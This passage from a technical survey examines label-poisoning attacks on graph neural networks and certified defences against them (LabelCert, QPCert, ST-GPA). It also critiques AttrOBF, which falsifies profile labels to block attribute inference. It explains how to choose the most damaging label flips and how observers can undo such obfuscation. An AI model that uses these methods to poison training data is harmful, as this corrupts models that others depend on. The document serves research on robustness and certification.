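| No deviations across splits | Deviations over five random seeds, but it is unclear whether the splits vary |
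| Only undefended victims | Avoided, with four older defences for comparison |
| Class-equalised splits | Avoided on the three main graphs, but present on two co-authorship graphs |
| Untuned models | 50 combinations of settings per method, but possibly not chosen again for each attack |
| Clean validation labels | Apparently avoided, since a 10% attack on Cora-ML flips 28 of the 280 labels |

The uncertainty about tuning could affect the results. The paper describes the settings as fixed across all experiments. If Bissessur and colleagues chose them on clean labels, the undefended GCN and the older defences may have done worse than they would have if retuned on the poisoned data. CoLAT also uses early stopping, and the paper doesn't specify which labels determine the stopping point. Using the clean test labels would give CoLAT an unfair advantage.

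The more serious gap is that nobody designed these attacks to defeat CoLAT. An attacker who knew about the detector could favour false labels that match a node's neighbours, for example by mislabelling papers that mostly cite work on the false topic. Such papers would get low scores in step 3. Bissessur and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack might weaken the defence, but they expect it to need heavy computation and leave it as an open problem. Testing more attacks can't rule out a stronger one, which is why *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) seeks a mathematical guarantee instead.

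## Label flipping solved exactly for very wide networks

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. Failed attacks cannot prove this, however many are tried. Most certificates are incomplete, meaning that they can fail to certify predictions that are safe. An exact certificate produces either a proof or a working attack for every prediction.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* presents its method, LabelCert, as the first exact certificate for neural networks against a poisoning attack. Unlike Metattack, LabelCert solves the bilevel problem for false labels without estimating the effect of training. It also doesn't replace the victim with a linear model. However, the victim must be an idealised network with infinitely wide hidden layers.

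### Replacing training with constraints

Let $f_\theta(G)_i$ be the network's score for node $i$. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a table with one value for each pair of nodes:

$$Q_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\left\langle\nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_i,\;\nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_j\right\rangle\right].$$

The average is over the random starting weights. If $Q_{ij}$ is large, a training step that raises the score of node $j$ also raises the score of node $i$. The kernel changes during training in an ordinary network but stays constant in the limit of infinite width, so there it describes the whole training process.

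*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) lists kernels for several GNNs. For the linearised GCN with one hidden layer, the formula reduces to $Q=2(\hat A^2X)(\hat A^2X)^\top$, so each entry is twice the inner product of two nodes' smoothed features. The kernel depends on the links and features but not on the labels, so LabelCert need only compute it once.

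Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1. The victim trains with a soft-margin loss, which penalises every labelled node whose score isn't on the correct side of zero by at least 1. An infinitely wide network trained this way makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, with kernel $Q$. The SVM gives each labelled node a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a fixed limit $C$. Its score for a test node $t$ is

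$$p_t=\sum_i\tilde y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the possibly false label of node $i$. The sign of the score decides the class.

The weights still depend on the labels, so there is still an inner problem. But SVM training is a convex problem, and its optimality conditions identify the solutions exactly. Let $r_i=\tilde y_i\sum_j\tilde y_j\alpha_jQ_{ij}$ be the margin of labelled node $i$, which is its score in favour of its own label. The conditions are:

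- If $r_i>1$, then $\alpha_i=0$.
- If $r_i<1$, then $\alpha_i=C$.
- If $r_i=1$, then $\alpha_i$ can be anything from 0 to $C$.

Any weights that satisfy these conditions for every labelled node are a result of training. LabelCert can therefore solve for the labels and weights together, using the conditions as constraints instead of running the training.

This single-level problem contains products of unknowns, which are hard for solvers. But a label is always +1 or −1, so the product $z_i=\tilde y_i\alpha_i$ is either $\alpha_i$ or $-\alpha_i$, and linear inequalities can express this exactly:

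$$|z_i|\le\alpha_i,\qquad \alpha_i-z_i\le C(1-\tilde y_i),\qquad \alpha_i+z_i\le C(1+\tilde y_i).$$

The inequalities force $z_i=\alpha_i$ when $\tilde y_i=1$ and $z_i=-\alpha_i$ when $\tilde y_i=-1$. The same method handles the second product, $\tilde y_iz_j$, which appears in the margins. Binary variables then record which of the three conditions applies to each node. This step needs upper limits on how far a margin can be from 1. Limits that are too low would exclude valid solutions, and limits high enough to avoid this are usually hard to find, but the paper derives them for this problem.

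The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. If $\hat p_t$ is the test node's score on clean labels, a standard solver minimises $\mathrm{sign}(\hat p_t)\sum_iz_iQ_{ti}$ over all labellings within the budget. A positive minimum proves that no permitted set of flips changes the prediction. Otherwise, the solution gives a set of flips that does. (The paper counts a score of exactly zero as an error.)

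### One node or the whole test set

The program above is a sample-wise certificate, which covers one test node at a time. A collective certificate covers all test nodes together under a single poisoned training set. It adds a binary variable $c_t$ for each test node, which is 1 if the node's prediction changes, and maximises $\sum_t c_t$.

In the earlier example with three training labels and two test nodes, flipping label 1 misclassifies only the first test node, and flipping label 2 misclassifies only the second. With a budget of one flip, neither node gets a sample-wise certificate, so adding up the individual results gives two possible errors. But no single flip causes both, so the collective certificate guarantees that one of the two predictions stays correct.

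Sample-wise certificates are the right measure when an attacker has one target. They overestimate the damage when the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy, because they assume the attacker can choose a different set of false labels for each node. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with four false labels out of 20, the sample-wise method certifies no GNN predictions, while the collective method certifies more than 40% for each GNN the paper plots.

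### Certified predictions on small graphs

Most of the experiments use graphs with two classes. PolBlogs already has two, and the paper keeps only the two largest classes of Cora-ML, Citeseer, Cora, Wiki-CS (links between Wikipedia articles) and Chameleon. The artificial graphs come from the same kind of random model as those in the study of whether Nettack changes a node's true class. Each graph has ten labelled nodes per class, so flipping one label changes 5% of them.

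The table gives the percentage of a GCN's predictions that the collective certificate guarantees will stay the same, whether or not they are correct. For the real graphs, the test set is a random sample of 50 unlabelled nodes, and each figure is an average over five random seeds.

| Graph (two classes) | Nodes | Edges | 1 flip | 2 flips | 4 flips | 6 flips | 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
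| Cora-ML | 1,245 | 2,500 | 86.4 | 55.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| Citeseer | 1,239 | 1,849 | 65.6 | 50.0 | 35.6 | 21.6 | 6.8 |
| Cora | 1,200 | 1,972 | 77.6 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 25.2 | 11.2 |
| Wiki-CS | 4,660 | 72,806 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 31.6 | 4.0 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 73.2 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 4.4 |
| Chameleon | 294 | 1,182 | 69.6 | 52.4 | 33.2 | 22.8 | 9.6 |
| Artificial | 200 | about 367 | 85.7 | 67.0 | 44.7 | 34.7 | 2.9 |

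Because the certificate is exact, these figures also measure the effect of the worst possible attack. On Citeseer, flipping the single most effective label changes about a third of the predictions.

On PolBlogs, the worst-case damage hardly grows between two and six flips, and Cora-ML shows a similar plateau from four to six. The paper notes that experiments with attacks hadn't revealed this, but doesn't explain the cause. Possibly, an attacker with a few flips can push every score towards one class, which changes only the predictions for the other class. If the attacker pushes towards the less common prediction, somewhat less than half of the predictions survive, as they do on both graphs. Changing the rest as well would require pushing scores both ways at once, which needs many more flips. All the collective results are for two classes, so they don't show whether the plateau also occurs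 with more.

The paper certifies each node separately on the full Citeseer graph, which has six classes, using 120 labels. A GCN classified 66% of the test nodes correctly, but only 10.7% were both correct and certified against one flip, and none were certified against two. For the linearised GCN, the figures were 35.3% for one flip and 9.3% for two. Flipping one well-chosen label out of 120 can therefore change most individual predictions, though each node may require a different flip.

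### Which models hold up best

Incomplete certificates are unreliable for comparing models, because a loose certificate can make a robust model look fragile. Exact certificates avoid this problem.

The linearised GCN usually did at least as well as the ordinary one. With two flips on PolBlogs, the certificate covered 89.6% of the linearised model's predictions and 42.4% of the ordinary GCN's. With three flips on the artificial graphs, the figures were 82.3% and 48.0%. On Wiki-CS with three flips, however, the linearised model was six percentage points behind. Adding layers mostly reduced robustness or made no difference, even in GCNs with skip connections, which feed earlier representations directly into later layers.

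Using the links helped against small attacks. With one flip on Cora-ML, the certificate covered 86.4% of the GCN's predictions but only 66.0% of those from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that ignores the links. With ten flips, the MLP did better, with 17.2% covered compared with 8.4% for the GCN. In the artificial graphs, denser links and stronger homophily also improved robustness until the budget became large.

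No model was best everywhere, and the rankings are uncertain. Each certificate is exact for one graph with one set of labelled nodes, but the averages depend on which nodes were labelled. With two flips on Cora-ML, the linearised GCN reached 63.2% and APPNP, which spreads predictions through the graph much as PageRank does, reached 62.4%. The standard deviations were about 9 and 12 points, so this difference means little.

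### Running time, and a simpler alternative

The two-class program for one test node has three yes-or-no variables per label, or 60 for 20 labels. Solving it took a few seconds to a few minutes on Cora-ML and Citeseer. The collective program took 4.2 hours on average on Cora-ML and up to three days in rare cases. Exact certificates for the six-class Citeseer graph took between one and 30 minutes each.

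Exact certification was too slow on the full Cora-ML graph, which has seven classes, so the paper used a relaxed version that lets the attacker choose separate false labels for each class's classifier. This version took about 20 minutes per node on average. On Citeseer, where both versions were practical, their results differed by at most 0.7 percentage points.

According to the paper, the only other exact method is to try every combination of flips, which it calls infeasible beyond one or two flips. That is true for the six-class Citeseer graph, where three flips allow about 35 million combinations, but doubtful for the two-class graphs. Twenty labels have only about a million possible labellings, and reversing all the labels just reverses every prediction, so fitting about 524,000 SVMs would cover every budget. At a hundredth of a second each, this would take about an hour and a half and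 give both the sample-wise and the collective certificates. The integer program becomes more useful with more labels. In one further test with 40 labels on the artificial graphs, 12 flips allow more than five billion combinations.

### What the proof assumes about the victim

Real networks have finite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the paper bounds the difference between its scores and the SVM's by a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt w$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. The constant is unknown, so we can't use the bound to check whether a particular network is wide enough for the certificate to hold. For a network of ordinary size, the certificate gives evidence about how such models behave but doesn't guarantee it.

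The proof also treats $C$ as fixed. A victim who chose $C$ again using the poisoned labels, as Lingam and colleagues recommend for realistic tests, could end up with a model that the certificate doesn't cover. The experiments use the same number of labels in each class, another practice they criticised.

### Why false features are harder to certify

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues had used the same approach a few months earlier for attackers who change node features. Their certificate, QPCert, covers attacks that move the feature vectors of selected nodes by up to a distance $\delta$, as well as backdoor attacks in which the attacker alters the test node itself.

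False features change the kernel, so the problem contains products $\alpha_jQ_{ij}$ of two continuous variables, which linear constraints can't express exactly. QPCert instead calculates a lower and an upper bound for each kernel value and lets the solver choose any value in between, including combinations that no actual set of features could produce. A QPCert certificate is therefore valid, but the lack of one doesn't mean that an attack exists.

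Gosch and colleagues compared the certificates with a gradient-based attack. The results nearly matched for small changes, but the gap widened as $\delta$ grew. The researchers suspect that the linearised GCN looked especially robust partly because its bounds were tighter. On two-class versions of Cora-ML and Wiki-CS, QPCert certified some predictions even when the attacker could alter the features of every labelled node, and it certified more for each GNN than for the MLP.

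### A faster exact method for labels

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found a condition that removes the inner problem. A labelled node's margin can't exceed $C\sum_j|Q_{ij}|$. If $C is small enough that this bound is at most 1 for every labelled node, every weight equals $C$, whatever the labels are. The prediction is then the sign of $\sum_i\tilde y_iQ_{ti}$, a vote in which each labelled node has a fixed influence.

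The attacker then does best by flipping the most influential supporting labels first. Suppose four labelled nodes have label +1 and kernel values of 4, 4, 3 and 1 with the test node. The score is 12. The first flip lowers it to 4 and the second to −4, so the prediction is safe against one flip but not two.

This makes exact certificates practical for much larger training sets. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the method still certified some correct predictions against 1,000 false labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested only images, but the argument requires only a kernel, so it should work for graphs too. However, a very small $C$ can reduce accuracy on clean labels, and the network still has to be very wide.

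### Certificates for edges and ordinary networks

Edge changes are harder still, because they alter the kernel and the attacker can choose from millions of node pairs. None of these methods handles them exactly. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides incomplete certificates against false labels, changed edges or both for GNNs of any width.

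Their method, ST-GPA, trains many models and takes a majority vote:

1. Divide the labels, the edges or both into $k$ groups, using a fixed function of the node features.
2. For each group, use only its own data to guess extra labels or edges.
3. Train one GNN on each enlarged group.
4. Classify each test node by majority vote.

A false label or a changed edge affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. If 60 of 80 models vote for class A and 20 for class B, an attacker needs at least 20 changes to tie the two classes. The certificate is incomplete because it assumes that a single change can always reverse a model's vote, which is often untrue. It also requires clean features, because the features determine the groups.

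Without step 2, the method fails on sparse graphs. Dividing Cora-ML's labels into 80 groups reduced a GCN's clean accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. The guessed labels restored it to around 80%. Accuracy was about 76% when the method divided the edges, and about 67% when it divided both the labels and the edges.

An MLP is a simple alternative under edge attacks because it ignores the links, so no edge change can affect it. Gosch and colleagues therefore count an edge certificate as useful only where its certified accuracy exceeds the MLP's accuracy. ST-GPA meets this standard on Cora-ML and PubMed for a range of budgets. With 800 groups, though, each Cora-ML model receives only about ten of the 7,981 original edges, so it has to rely mainly on the features and labels. Much of its robustness comes from having so few real edges for the attacker to corrupt.

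ST-GPA also needs many more labels than LabelCert's experiments used. In one test on Cora-ML, 40% of the nodes, or about 1,100, were labelled, while Gosch and colleagues put LabelCert's limit at 100 to 200 labels. The label version of ST-GPA works on Arxiv, but guessing edges is too computationally demanding at that size. Both kinds of guess rely on homophily, so the method isn't suited to graphs without it.

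## AttrOBF, false profile entries as privacy protection

False labels can also protect the people whose data a model uses. A company or a stalker can collect the public part of a social network and train a GNN to infer what some users have left off their profiles, such as their political views. In *Adversary for Social Good*, Li, Chen and Wu (2023) propose AttrOBF ("attribute-obfuscating attack"), which spoils such a model with false profile entries.

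The person training the model is usually called the victim, and whoever plans the false entries is called the attacker. Here the victim is the one invading people's privacy, so "observer" and "protector" are clearer names. The observer uses the attribute values that some users state openly as training labels to predict the values of users who don't.

Kumar, Ryan and Shao (2020), in a paper with the same main title, had already used attacks on GNNs to protect privacy by hiding family ties that links and face photos can reveal.

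AttrOBF's observer has the graph, the features and the stated attributes, and trains a new model on them. In *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?*, Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues (2023) studied a weaker observer, who can only query a GNN that someone else has trained. Querying the GNN generally revealed little more than ordinary methods for filling in missing values did. This doesn't show that AttrOBF's observer is harmless, because that observer uses the data directly.

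### Why the protector changes stated attributes

Li and colleagues chose to falsify attributes because the alternatives looked impractical. An attack on features produces new numbers for the feature matrix, but a real profile consists of posts, photos and activity, and it is hard to find a post that would produce exactly those numbers. Users also can't rewire a network at will, especially one built on private interactions, such as Facebook.

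A stated attribute is much easier to change, since the user only has to edit a profile field. The observer needs stated attributes as training labels, so the false value directly enters the training data.

The objection to feature changes is weaker for text. In a companion article, also titled *Adversary for Social Good*, Li, Chen and Wu (2023) protect attributes by altering the text that users post. The objection to link changes applies mainly to users acting alone. A platform that publishes its data can alter links itself, which is how NetFense works.

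Write $y_l$ for the true values of the $n_l$ users who state the attribute, $\tilde y_l$ for the values the protector has them publish, and $y_u$ for the private values of everyone else. The protector's problem is

$$\max_{\tilde y_l}\;\mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(A,X),\,y_u\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}\left(f_\theta(A,X),\,\tilde y_l\right),\quad\|\tilde y_l-y_l\|_0\le\epsilon n_l.$$

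The graph $A$ and the features $X$ stay fixed. The number $\epsilon$ is the share of stated values that may be false, and is unrelated to the privacy budget also written $\epsilon$.

### Four obstacles

The protector doesn't know $y_u$, since those values are private. AttrOBF trains a linearised GCN on the true stated values and uses its predictions instead, as Meta-Self does. The first author's thesis, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Li, 2022), also considers setting aside some of the stated values as a test set. The protector couldn't then falsify those values, which might include the most effective ones to falsify.

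The protector also doesn't know the observer's model, so AttrOBF uses the linearised GCN as a surrogate and relies on the protection transferring to the real model. It assumes that the protector has the whole graph, all the features and every stated value. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable because the observer will collect the same data later, after the protector has altered it. The assumption is much more realistic for a platform than for an individual user.

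If the surrogate uses squared error, retraining is not a problem, because the closed form derived for label flipping gives the trained weights as a fixed matrix times the published labels.

The false values must still be chosen, and that choice is discrete. With 40 stated values and two classes, there are about 138 billion ways to change exactly 20 of them. With 120 values and six classes, the number of ways to change 60 has 77 digits. Li and colleagues therefore search by gradient, which requires a smooth substitute for picking one value.

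### Gumbel-Softmax

The protector assigns each user who states the attribute a list of probabilities $p_0,\dots,p_{k-1}$, one for each of the $k$ values the user could publish, and adjusts them so that values drawn from them do as much damage as possible.

One way to draw a value $i$ with probability $p_i$ is to draw a uniform random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each value, compute $g_i=-\ln(-\ln u_i)$, which follows the Gumbel distribution, and pick the value with the largest $\ln p_i+g_i$. All the randomness is now in $g_i$, but the pick still jumps from one value to another as the probabilities change, so it has no useful gradient.

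Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replace the pick with a softmax:

$$\phi_i=\frac{\exp\left((\ln p_i+g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left((\ln p_j+g_j)/\tau\right)}.$$

The result is a mixture of values instead of a single one, and it changes smoothly with the probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the mixture is to a single choice. Suppose a user has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two values, and the random draws are $g=(0.2,\,0.5)$. The two sums are then −0.16 and −0.70, so an ordinary draw would pick the first value. The table shows the mixture at three temperatures.

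| Temperature | Share of first value | Share of second value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

At a high temperature, the protector optimises mixtures that nobody could publish, such as a profile that is 51% one career and 49% another. Lowering the temperature brings the mixtures closer to real profile entries, but when it is very low, the gradients vary widely from one draw to the next. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training, keeping it above zero.

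AttrOBF keeps the temperature fixed at 0.2. Of the five settings Li and colleagues tried, from 0.2 to 10, this one did the most damage in every task. It was also the lowest, so a lower one might work better. Li and colleagues describe the gradient estimate as unbiased, which is true for the smoothed problem, but at any temperature above zero it is only an approximation for the real problem, which uses whole values.

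The full method works as follows:

1. Train the linearised GCN on the true stated values and predict the private ones.
2. Compute the fixed matrix that turns published labels into trained weights.
3. For 1,000 rounds, draw new random numbers, form the mixtures, calculate the loss on the predicted private values, and adjust the probabilities to increase it.
4. Find each user's most probable value. Where it differs from the true one, it is a candidate lie. Publish the $\epsilon n_l$ candidates with the highest probabilities.

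The budget applies only in step 4, so the search in step 3 proceeds as if every stated value could change. A high probability shows that the search has converged on a false value, but it doesn't show how much damage that value would do without the other false values, which could lead to a poor choice when the budget is small. The exact method that Lingam and colleagues later developed for a similar linear model includes the budget from the start.

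### Five inference tasks

Li and colleagues tested AttrOBF on the full PolBlogs graph of 1,490 blogs and on Facebook friendships at two American universities, Yale (8,578 users) and Rochester (4,563 users). The private attributes were political leaning, career (which has two values in the data), gender and class year.

Each task had 20 training labels per class, 500 further labels for validation and up to 1,000 test users. The main observer was a two-layer GCN trained after the profile entries were falsified.

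The comparison included two simpler methods of falsification, which gave random values either to randomly chosen users or to the users with the most links. One variant of AttrOBF replaced its surrogate with label propagation, and another replaced its squared error with cross-entropy. The table gives the observer's accuracy when half the training labels could be falsified.

| Task | Classes | Clean data | Random users | Most-linked users | Label-propagation variant | Cross-entropy variant | AttrOBF |
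|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolBlogs, politics | 2 | 81.1 | 55.7 | 37.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 35.7 |
| Yale, career | 2 | 88.1 | 61.2 | 47.2 | 49.4 | 38.6 | 30.5 |
| Rochester, gender | 2 | 71.4 | 46.7 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 31.0 | 27.1 |
| Yale, class year | 6 | 84.5 | 72.0 | 53.1 | 45.5 | 43.8 | 43.3 |
| Rochester, class year | 5 | 82.8 | 69.6 | 54.2 | 43.5 | 42.1 | 41.5 |

AttrOBF lowered accuracy the most in every task. However, its lead over the cross-entropy variant on class year is only about half a point, less than the sampling error alone, which is about 1.6 points with 1,000 test users. Li and colleagues don't report how results varied across splits.

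They also write that random lies reduced accuracy only slightly, but on the two-class tasks the loss was about 25 points or more. If half the labels in a two-class task are false at random, the labels carry almost no information, so accuracy should fall to about 50%. With six classes, the true value is still more common than any single false one, which explains why the observer still predicted class year at Yale with 72% accuracy.

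AttrOBF, which guesses the test users' private attributes, performed almost as well as a version given the true values. The next table compares the two.

| Task | True values known | Values predicted |
|---|---|---|
| PolBlogs, politics | 33.1 | 35.7 |
| Yale, career | 29.3 | 30.5 |
| Rochester, gender | 25.7 | 27.1 |
| Yale, class year | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| Rochester, class year | 40.9 | 41.5 |

Li and colleagues attribute the small gap to the surrogate's good predictions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was largest on PolBlogs, while clean accuracy was lowest for gender at Rochester.

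The false values also transferred to other models. Li and colleagues tested the linearised GCN, the ordinary GCN, a GAT and GCN-LP, which combines a GCN with label propagation. On PolBlogs, accuracy was 35.6% for the linearised GCN, 35.7% for the GCN and 36.4% for GCN-LP. For gender at Rochester, the figures were 33.5%, 27.1% and 34.2%, so the attack worked better on the ordinary GCN than on the linearised GCN, the surrogate's own architecture. Overall, the attack was weaker against the GAT and GCN-LP than against the other two. All four models average over neighbours and none had a defence, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

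### Twenty users out of 1,490, or out of 40

Li and colleagues stress that even at its highest rate, AttrOBF changes only ten users per class, which they consider practical in such large graphs. On PolBlogs, that is 20 blogs, which make up 1.3% of the nodes but half of the training labels. The table shows how much the percentage changed depends on the denominator.

| Task | False values | Share of all nodes | Share of training and validation labels | Share of training labels |
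|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolBlogs, politics | 20 | 1.3% | 3.7% | 50% |
| Yale, career | 20 | 0.2% | 3.7% | 50% |
| Rochester, gender | 20 | 0.4% | 3.7% | 50% |
| Yale, class year | 60 | 0.7% | 9.7% | 50% |
| Rochester, class year | 50 | 1.1% | 8.3% | 50% |

The share of training labels that are false is the relevant share for predicting damage, since the model never trains on the attributes of the other nodes. Adding a million users who state nothing would greatly reduce the share of nodes with false entries, but the share of false training labels would stay the same. In 2019 work on label propagation, Liu and colleagues found that models with more labelled nodes tended to resist poisoning better, because correct labels can offset a few false ones.

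On a real network, far more than 40 people state their career or gender. If half of the Yale users did so, there would be 4,289 statements, and falsifying half of them would take about 2,100 people. The 20 lies from the experiment would hardly matter, because an observer who drew 40 training labels at random from those statements would pick up an average of 0.2 false ones. AttrOBF works with 20 lies only if the observer has no other labels.

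In the experiments, the observer also had true labels, because AttrOBF alters only the training labels and leaves the 500 validation labels unchanged. Lingam and colleagues found this flaw, among others, in label-flipping evaluations. It is severe here because a real observer could use those 500 labels instead of the 40 training labels. The experiments also use class-equalised splits and undefended victim models, both of which Lingam and colleagues criticised.

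### Why an accuracy of 27% is not concealment

Li and colleagues treat lower prediction accuracy as better protection. By that measure, their best result is for gender in the Rochester dataset, where accuracy fell from 71.4% to 27.1%. But gender has only two values in this dataset, so an observer who reverses every prediction is right 72.9% of the time, more often than without the false entries. On PolBlogs, reversing the predictions gives 64.3% accuracy.

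The next table shows the accuracy an observer can reach if they know whether to reverse the predictions. Each figure is the accuracy from the main results table or 100 minus that accuracy, whichever is higher.

| Task | Clean data | Random users | Most-linked users | AttrOBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolBlogs, politics | 81.1 | 55.7 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| Yale, career | 88.1 | 61.2 | 52.8 | 69.5 |
| Rochester, gender | 71.4 | 53.3 | 57.9 | 72.9 |

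In all three tasks, AttrOBF protects users less well by this measure than either of the simpler methods of falsifying entries, because it lowers accuracy too far.

A saboteur wants the model to make errors, but someone protecting privacy wants its predictions to be unrelated to the truth. Suppose two values are equally common and the model is correct with probability $a$ for each. The information that one prediction gives about a user, in bits, is then

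$$I(a)=1+a\log_2a+(1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

This is zero at $a=0.5$ and has the same value at $a$ and $1-a$. With the Rochester accuracies, a prediction gives 0.14 bits of information on clean data and 0.16 bits after AttrOBF.

The right target is therefore the accuracy of someone who guesses without seeing the data. With two equally common values, that is 50%. If one value is more common, always guessing it is right more often, so the target is higher. Li and colleagues don't give the class sizes, so the tables can't show exactly how close each method came.

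Reaching that target would also take fewer false entries. In the two-class tasks, accuracy started well above 50% and ended well below it, so it was presumably close to 50% at some lower rate of falsification. Beyond that point, each additional false entry gave the observer more information.

Even 50% accuracy overall doesn't protect users if the model's errors follow a pattern. Suppose a university has two equally large halls of residence, and the model is right about everyone in one hall and wrong about everyone in the other. Its accuracy is 50%, but an observer who knows the true value for one person in each hall can work out all the rest. The protector therefore needs to keep the model's accuracy at chance level within every group the observer can distinguish.

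On class year, AttrOBF had the opposite problem. The observer was still right 43% and 42% of the time, more than twice the 17% and 20% expected from guessing at random among six and five equally common values, respectively. The observer may also be able to correct some of the errors, for example if the model assigned most members of one year to the next. But this depends on which errors the model makes, and Li and colleagues report only how many.

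### How an observer would know to reverse the predictions

An observer who trusts a model with 27% accuracy will draw mostly wrong conclusions. To avoid this, the observer needs evidence about the true values that doesn't come from the false entries.

An observer who knows a few of the users may be able to tell whether to reverse the model's predictions. Suppose the observer knows the true gender of some randomly chosen users and reverses the predictions if the model is wrong about most of them. At Rochester, this rule gives the right decision 87% of the time with five users and 97% with 15. On PolBlogs, where accuracy is closer to 50%, it gives the right decision 87% of the time with 15 users. The observer can often tell a user's gender from a first name and a blog's politics from a few posts.

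Held-out profile statements also work, even if some are false. If a share $f$ of them is false, independently of the model's errors, the model agrees with a statement with probability

$$a(1-f)+(1-a)f.$$

With $a=0.271$ and 10% of the statements false, the agreement is 32%, which is still low enough to raise suspicion. The agreement is 50% regardless of the model's accuracy only when half of the statements are false, and the observer then can't infer the accuracy from it. In the experiments, none of the 500 validation labels were false, so a routine accuracy check would have revealed the problem.

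An observer who knows that a platform uses AttrOBF would have reason to suspect a reversal even without this evidence. A protector can avoid this problem by aiming for chance-level accuracy, because the observer then gains nothing by reversing the predictions. But this would be difficult to achieve on an unknown model. At Rochester, the same false values gave accuracies that differed by about seven points across three models.

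### Who lies, and for whose benefit

AttrOBF falsifies the profile entries of users who stated the attribute, but the accuracy figures measure protection for a different group, the users whose values the observer lacks. At Yale, 20 people would publish a false career to protect more than 8,500 others.

Li's thesis points out that users who falsify their entries protect themselves as well as others. It adds that some users would rather disclose an attribute than misrepresent themselves, in which case the attribute may not be private for them. But users who have stated an attribute openly are probably the ones who least mind others knowing it, so AttrOBF depends on false entries from the users with the least reason to make them.

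The false entries also have drawbacks. Someone with the wrong class year on their profile is harder for old classmates to find, and a blogger with the wrong political label may lose readers. Li and colleagues argue that AttrOBF preserves the network's usefulness because links and features stay the same, but this is true only for uses that don't need the falsified attribute. Other users can suffer too, since an observer who infers their politics incorrectly may wrongly treat them as opponents.

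No ordinary user could work out which 20 people should enter false values, because the calculation needs the whole graph and everyone's stated values. Li and colleagues propose that the platform run AttrOBF on its servers. The tool could alter attribute values before the platform publishes its data, or warn users about the risk and let them change their own entries.

If the platform only warns users, they decide what to do, but if it alters the data for them, it may publish false statements about them under their names. Li and colleagues don't say whether the platform would ask users first. It would also keep the true values, so users would have no protection from the platform itself.

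A platform that controls all the published values could more simply leave the attribute out. The observer in these experiments would then have no labels to train on, and nobody would have to lie. Falsifying makes more sense for a group of users who can't stop others from stating the truth, because false entries, unlike blank ones, can counteract true ones.

Users could also lie without coordinating. If each person states one of two values truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4, nobody can be sure that a particular entry is true. This is a simple form of local differential privacy, with a privacy budget of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. It protects people who state the attribute more than those who don't, because a model can still learn from labels that are mostly true.

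### Coordinating the lies

In "algorithmic collective action", a group of users change their data together to influence a model. In the standard formulation, which *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) uses, a firm trains on a mix of data that group members have altered according to a shared rule and unaltered data from everyone else. In one common strategy, members change both features and labels so that the classifier learns to associate a planted signal with their chosen label.

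AttrOBF needs closer coordination, because the protector has to tell each selected person what false information to put in their profile. Karan, Kalle and colleagues (2025) found in *Sync or Sink* that a high rate of mistakes in following a plan could reduce a group's success rate from 100% to just under 60% in some scenarios.

Several groups may also try to influence the same system. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive bounds on a group's influence that the group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the other groups' sizes and strategies. They check these bounds on synthetic data and US Census data.

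*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's observation that small, homogeneous groups cooperate more easily when they can penalise members who don't comply. In the paper's tests on a recommender system, a group's size mattered more than its homogeneity. The users of a social network are numerous and varied, and they have few ways to penalise someone who goes back to entering true profile information.

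These studies concern classifiers and recommenders in general, not GNNs. In a graph, the effect also depends on who takes part. Giving random values to the best-connected users at Yale reduced the accuracy of class-year prediction to 53.1%, compared with 72.0% for the same number of randomly chosen users. A campaign would therefore depend heavily on persuading a few well-connected people, whose false entries would also be the most noticeable.

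### Observers with better methods

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only ordinary GNNs and that an observer with a more robust model could weaken AttrOBF. They call this an arms race and argue that their approach remains valid because more sophisticated attacks could always follow. But the observer has the advantage of timing, because once the false entries are public, the observer can store the data and retrain on it whenever a better defence appears, and the protector can't alter that copy.

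CoLAT, the defence that changes suspicious labels during training, is one such improvement. When Bissessur and colleagues combined it with GraphSAGE on Cora-ML, accuracy stayed above 72% under a multi-class attack that made up to 30% of the labels false. They didn't test AttrOBF or a rate of 50%. With two classes and half the labels false, correct labels are no longer the majority, so a defence that relies on agreement between neighbours might settle on the reversed labels. The observer would then still need outside evidence to tell the true labels from the reversed ones.

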